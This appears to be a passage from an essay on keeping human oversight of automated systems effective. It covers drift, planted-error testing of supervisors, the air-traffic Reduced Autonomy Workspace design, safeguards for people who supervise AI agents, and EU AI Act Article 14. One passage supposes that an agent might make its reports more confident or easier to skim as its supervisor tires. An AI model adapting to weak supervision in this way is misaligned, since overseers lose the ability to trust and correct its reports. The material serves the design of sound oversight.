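Drift is easy to find after an accident, because an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the small changes that led to it and ignore similar changes in organisations where nothing went wrong. People adapt rules all the time, and they call it learning when the result is good. Unless somebody can recognise drift beforehand, the theory can be used to explain any disaster after it happens but not to predict one.

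Given the definition of drift, one way to test for it without waiting for an accident is to check whether anyone decided on the whole change. Sam's developers compare each release with the one before. They could also compare it with release 1, listing who noticed conflicts, chose plans and judged the goal then and who does so now. If the people responsible would have rejected the move from release 1 to release 5 as a single proposal, the system has drifted. If they would have accepted it knowing the same facts, the small steps were only a cautious way to carry out a sound decision.

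The supervisor's behaviour provides other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, whether they spend no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether they no longer ask for information when more is at stake. None of these signs is conclusive, because an experienced supervisor also works faster and a better machine gives less reason to object.

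Developers can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors. Suppose Sam used to reject 6% of proposals and now rejects 2%. The developers mix 50 known errors, made harmless, into her work over several weeks. If she catches 30 of them, as she did a year ago, the machine has probably improved. If she catches 10, she has lost skill or attention, and the developers can learn little about the machine from her low rejection rate. Fifty errors are too few to measure her catch rate precisely, but enough to tell these two results apart.

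A team can detect the kind of drift that Vaughan described by recording every time the system exceeded a limit and the team responded by changing the limit. The change may be right if a new test showed that the old value was too strict. But if the only argument was that nothing had gone wrong so far, the standard has drifted, even if no accident ever follows.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting such evidence amounts to surveillance of workers, and that employers may use the data to judge their performance. A measure can also become unreliable once people know about it, since a supervisor who has to spend 30 seconds on each review can leave the window open and look elsewhere. Planted errors are harder to evade, but they test only for mistakes the developers already know how to make. Sam might catch all 50 and still not notice that the drones are flying low over a playground.

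## How to keep people able to notice and change the frame

Planted errors can show whether Sam still reads the proposals she approves, but not whether she could do anything about a wrong frame. When optimisation has pushed operators out of the loop, Lundberg and colleagues suggest showing them how the machine reaches its decisions and giving them new leverage points for changing those decisions.

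### What to show and what to let people change

The drone study describes each remedy in about one sentence. The table shows what each could mean in release 5 of Sam's system, where the model decides everything.

| Level of control | What Sam could see | What Sam could change |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Values | How many conflicts the software accepts, and how much delay and noise it accepts to avoid one | The limits, within a range that the city council has approved |
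| 5. Effect goals | Every goal in force, who set it and when | Suspend a goal in one area for a few hours, or ask the council for a new one |
| 6. Frames | Which data the software uses, which problems it can recognise and which remedies it can choose | Bring in other data, request a remedy that is not on the list, or take an area out of the software's control while somebody investigates |

This is more than most people mean by an explanation. The software could truthfully report that it sent a fleet lower because this removed three conflicts. Sam would understand the decision but still not know that nobody was counting noise.

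Seeing a problem is also of little use without a way to act on it. The lawyers in the Robodebt case understood what was wrong with averaging but could not stop the debts. Conversely, if Sam could relax a limit but not see its effects, she might unknowingly send more drones over houses.

Changing the frame is the hardest of these to provide for. Lundberg and colleagues describe decisions on three timescales: the design of the system, the regulations and targets that govern it, and the operator's minute-to-minute work. Each limits the ones after it. If the designers never built tubes of airspace into the system, Sam's leverage point may have to be a person who can order the change and must answer her by a set date.

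The researchers also suggest studying screens that highlight who has what autonomy. Such a screen might show whether Sam, the council or the software can change each goal, which would at least reveal any goal that nobody remembers setting.

### When the automation should consult a person

A display helps only while somebody is looking at it. In the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, a design approach, the automation contacts the person when it reaches the limit of what it can or may do alone. This is meant to avoid a sudden handover in which the person has to understand both the traffic and what the automation has been doing with it.

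*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, describes the same idea under another name. The manuscript is undated, but it uses the same traffic scenario and appears to be an earlier draft of the design.

In the scenario, set in a future control room, the automation resolves conflicts and carries out plans, mostly on levels 1 to 3, while the controller sets goals and deals with neighbouring sectors. Two aircraft at the same altitude are about to pass less than the required five nautical miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly right, but this would take it too close to the next sector. Turning it left would break no rule but would lengthen the flight. The automation has no authority to ask the neighbouring controller for an exception, so it consults its own controller.

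The system could ask the controller whether to turn the aircraft left or right, but she would then have to study the positions, work out why the question arose and compare the alternatives with her goals. Nylin and colleagues prefer a question about the goals themselves. The system would explain that the best solution takes the aircraft 1.7 nautical miles closer to the next sector than the rules allow and that there is no conflicting traffic there, then ask whether this is acceptable. Both questions leave the decision to the controller, but the second is better because it is framed in terms of the goals she already works with.

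The timing of each question also matters. Suppose the automation needs an answer by 14:20 and the designers have allowed the controller three minutes to think, so the question must reach her by 14:17. It should not arrive too early either, because the problem may disappear and early questions pile up, so she might set 14:10 as the earliest time. Between 14:10 and 14:17, the automation uses signs such as her eye movements and her use of the system to find a moment when she is not busy. If it finds none, it turns the aircraft left without asking. The timing adapts to her, but the level of the questions stays the same so that she knows what to expect.

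This is suitable only for decisions that are safe to miss. An unanswered question means a few extra miles of flying, but emergencies still need alarms and back-up systems.

The testing was very limited. The researchers ran the scenario in a real-time simulator, but the automation did not exist, so they scripted its actions. They used the playback to draw Scores of the controller and the automation working in parallel. They report no trial in which controllers answered the questions, so the advantage of the better wording is plausible but unmeasured. The design also assumes that the automation can detect how busy somebody is.

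The approach has a more basic weakness when the frame is wrong, because the automation consults the controller only when it detects a limit. Drones that fly low over a playground break none of the rules in Sam's software, so nothing would prompt a question. A controller who no longer needs to look at the traffic also has fewer chances to notice when a question describes it badly. Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks has the same weakness, since it depends on the classifier recognising something as dangerous.

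Designers could partly fix this by adding triggers from outside the frame, though somebody would still have to think of what to measure. For example, the software could consult Sam whenever the number of homes under busy low routes rises by a fifth, even though it is not trying to reduce that number.

### Giving people a chance to notice

The drone researchers did not test their idea of a map layer for crowds or noise, and a 2013 study gives good reason to doubt that displaying the data would be enough. Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and put a picture of a gorilla into one scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists did not see it.

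Sam might likewise overlook a school on her map because she is searching for conflicts. It would probably work better to have someone with a different task look for what she misses. Once a month, a city planner could look at a week of traffic on a map that shows homes, schools and complaints but no conflicts. Sam could keep the simpler map that helps her work quickly.

Regular work without the machine is another safeguard, and it matters which part of the work people practise. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, using different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed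 instruments.

This suggests that Sam should practise judging the traffic more than drawing geofences. The study does not show how much practice she would need. A simulator contains only the problems its developers put in, so if it has no playground, she can practise for years without learning to notice one. Recordings of real traffic that include the streets below would be better material.

Having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's answer protects them from being led by it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, one that made participants wait for the AI's suggestion and one that showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its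 interface by user satisfaction may well reject the safer one.

The experiment measured errors within a fixed task. To make reframing more likely, the designer would also have to ask an open-ended question. For example, Sam could write a sentence about what is wrong with the traffic before the software shows her any conflicts or remedies. If she has to choose from a list of conflict types, she judges independently only within the software's frame.

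Reviewing a random sample gives people regular contact with ordinary cases for a manageable amount of work. The reviewer should see where the drones flew as well as the software's summary, and should be free to object to a change even if it broke no rule. The argument for using sampling to find wrong frames is still based on calculation.

### Safeguards for people who supervise agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the supervisor, and they propose six groups of safeguards. Developers would build some into the agent, and employers would organise the rest.

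| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Before an important step, the user says what evidence would change their mind, or chooses among alternatives |
| Decision design | People approve only what needs judgement, and the agent presents related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants errors, tracks review times and compares the agent's summaries with its logs |
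| Training and exercises | People do the task without AI and learn which errors to expect and how to notice that their attention is slipping |
| Workload and scheduling | Supervisors take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long sessions |
| Role design | The supervisor knows the work, gains nothing from approving it and has no target for output |

They drew these proposals from earlier research and added a few of their own. One new proposal is to check whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could mean that the agent is adapting to weak supervision. They did not test the full set together or any of the new proposals.

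Their advice on combining safeguards is still useful. Breaks, planted errors, audits and separate roles keep working after a supervisor's judgement has slipped, so an employer with a tired team should probably start with those. A question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" only works if the supervisor is still willing to think. Too much friction can also defeat its purpose. If Sam has to answer that question 400 times a day, she will soon give a standard reply without thinking about it.

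Separate roles are hard to arrange for a coding agent, because the user who approves a command usually wants the job finished. A company could have a colleague approve the few irreversible commands and leave the rest to the classifier.

These safeguards mostly help people do the supervision they have been given, so somebody also has to review the instructions those people follow. A rested and well-trained officer in the Robodebt scheme, with no target to meet, would still have had instructions to treat a discrepancy as a debt.

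### A review for each increase in automation

The best time to do this is when a team proposes to automate more. The procedure below is an untested suggestion. The example is release 4 of Sam's system, in which the developers let the model act at 80% confidence instead of 95%.

1. Name the frame. The team writes down what problem the change should solve. Here, drones wait too long for Sam, and the model resolves conflicts about as well as she does.
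2. Name what the frame leaves uncounted. The team asks Sam, residents and the hospital, and measures at least one of the things they mention. It finds that the number of homes under busy low routes rose from 700 to 1,500 in the previous release.
3. Say who may change the frame. The council can order the team to count noise, and it has 30 days to reply to a request. The developers cannot reply on its behalf.
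4. Record the step. The record compares the new release with release 1 as well as with release 3. Sam would make 8 decisions a day, compared with 40 now and 400 originally.
5. Set a condition for reversing it. If more than 1,800 homes are under busy low routes after three months, the threshold returns to 95%. The employer keeps enough trained operators to make 40 decisions a day again.

With the figures in the original example, release 4 would put 2,400 homes under those routes and trigger the reversal. The condition works because it uses a measure the developers were not trying to improve. A limit on conflicts would not have triggered it, because conflicts fell.

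Annett and Giordano (2026) argue for similar measures for military AI in *Losing the Loop*, but do not test them. They want commanders to adjust the degree of autonomy to the mission and its risks, with compulsory human checks at set thresholds and decision logs that others can audit. They also point out that people's authority moves into design and authorisation as systems become more autonomous, which is a good reason to settle at that stage who may change the frame.

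One weakness of this procedure is that the team has to list things it may not have thought of. Asking outsiders helps, and the review after three months gives them another chance to object, but the procedure will still miss some harms. Using it for every small update would also waste time. A sensible rule is to use it whenever somebody proposes a higher degree of automation for a control activity, including through retraining or a new threshold.

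The procedure should allow some human checks to be removed. If the council knows about the noise and still prefers 36 fewer conflicts a day, the team should go ahead. Anyone who proposes restoring a human check should have to answer the same questions, including how many extra conflicts it would cause.

### Reading a quarterly record

Between reviews, the team can watch for signs of drift. This invented record comes from a version of Sam's control room where she approves or rejects each proposal.

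| Sign | Same quarter last year | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 94% | 98% |
| Median time per decision | 20 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Planted errors caught | 30 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Times somebody questioned the frame | 3 | 0 |
| Who set the six goals and limits in force | Council 5, supplier 1 | Council 3, supplier 3 |

The approval rate and decision time could be good news, but Sam's results on the planted errors make that much less likely. Sam used to catch 60% of them and now catches 28%, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

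The team can use that rate to estimate what she misses. Suppose she never rejects a good proposal and finds real errors as easily as planted ones. Last year she rejected 6% of proposals and caught 60% of the planted errors, so about 10% of all proposals were bad, including the 4% she missed. This year she rejected 2% and caught 28%, so about 7% of all proposals were bad, including the 5% she missed. The machine has improved, but slightly more bad proposals are getting through.

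That last comparison is uncertain because the team planted only 50 errors. Her true catch rate could be from about 17% to 42%, and the share getting past her from under 3% to over 9%. The team can be fairly confident that she is catching less, but not that the whole system has become worse. The team could plant more errors, give her a break or some manual practice, and measure again. If she still adds little, removing her from this activity may be the better option under the cost formula.

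Nobody questioned the frame this quarter, but that alone may mean little. If people normally question it three times a quarter, about one quarter in 20 will have no questions by chance. The team should count a question even if the answer was that the frame was fine. It should not set a target, or people will invent questions to meet it.

The team can interpret the last row without statistics. Two limits that the council used to set now come from the supplier, perhaps because an update replaced them with default values. The team should ask the council to confirm or reject both, even if the new values are better. This problem is unrelated to Sam's attention, and a record of her performance alone would not have revealed it.

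### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy.

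A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment came into force six days before that date and delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

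Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. This could be a problem for drift, because a supplier may argue that no single release changed the design significantly.

Article 14 would probably not apply directly to Sam's system. Aviation has its own EU safety law, and the AI Act mainly requires future aviation rules to take the Act's requirements into account. Systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits are on the high-risk list, but the Act might still not cover a European Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, and averaging somebody's earnings is such a rule.

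Even where Article 14 applies, it concerns the system's operation and outputs more than its goals. An overseer can reject a result or stop the system, but gains no right to have it count something else. The Act's duties to manage risks and, for some users, to assess effects on fundamental rights come closer to addressing the frame, but they fall on organisations rather than on the individual overseer.

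### Green's criticism and the replies

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies can therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without correcting them. The government and the supplier can shift responsibility to the person overseeing the algorithm, who may be blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

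Green instead proposes putting the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

The coding-agent experiment supports the first part of his argument, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands. But Yan's participants caught more than half of the unwanted actions, which suggests that how often people fail depends partly on the design.

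Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can be effective if the person has enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Mitchell and colleagues build on this in their advice on roles. They also agree with Green that current frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet the demands on them. They want developers and employers to create the right conditions before relying on a supervisor.

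Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that human overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail. His principles include collective decisions, limited terms of office and a duty to give reasons. Laux offers another way to move responsibility from the individual to the institution, more than a rebuttal of Green.

Article 14 can fairly be read as requiring effective oversight, which merely placing a person at a screen would not provide. But the article sets no minimum rate for catching errors. Unless regulators or technical standards require evidence that people catch errors, a company can document its stop button and training course without providing any, and Green's criticism would then apply in full.

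Dropping the requirement would not fix a faulty algorithm either, and might remove somebody's only means of stopping it. It makes more sense to keep the power to intervene but not count it as a safeguard until someone has measured its effect. An agency could plant errors and publish how many the system stops with and without the person. If the person added as little as the 0.6 percentage points that the testers would have added to Claude Code's classifier, the agency would have to justify the system as if nobody were checking it.
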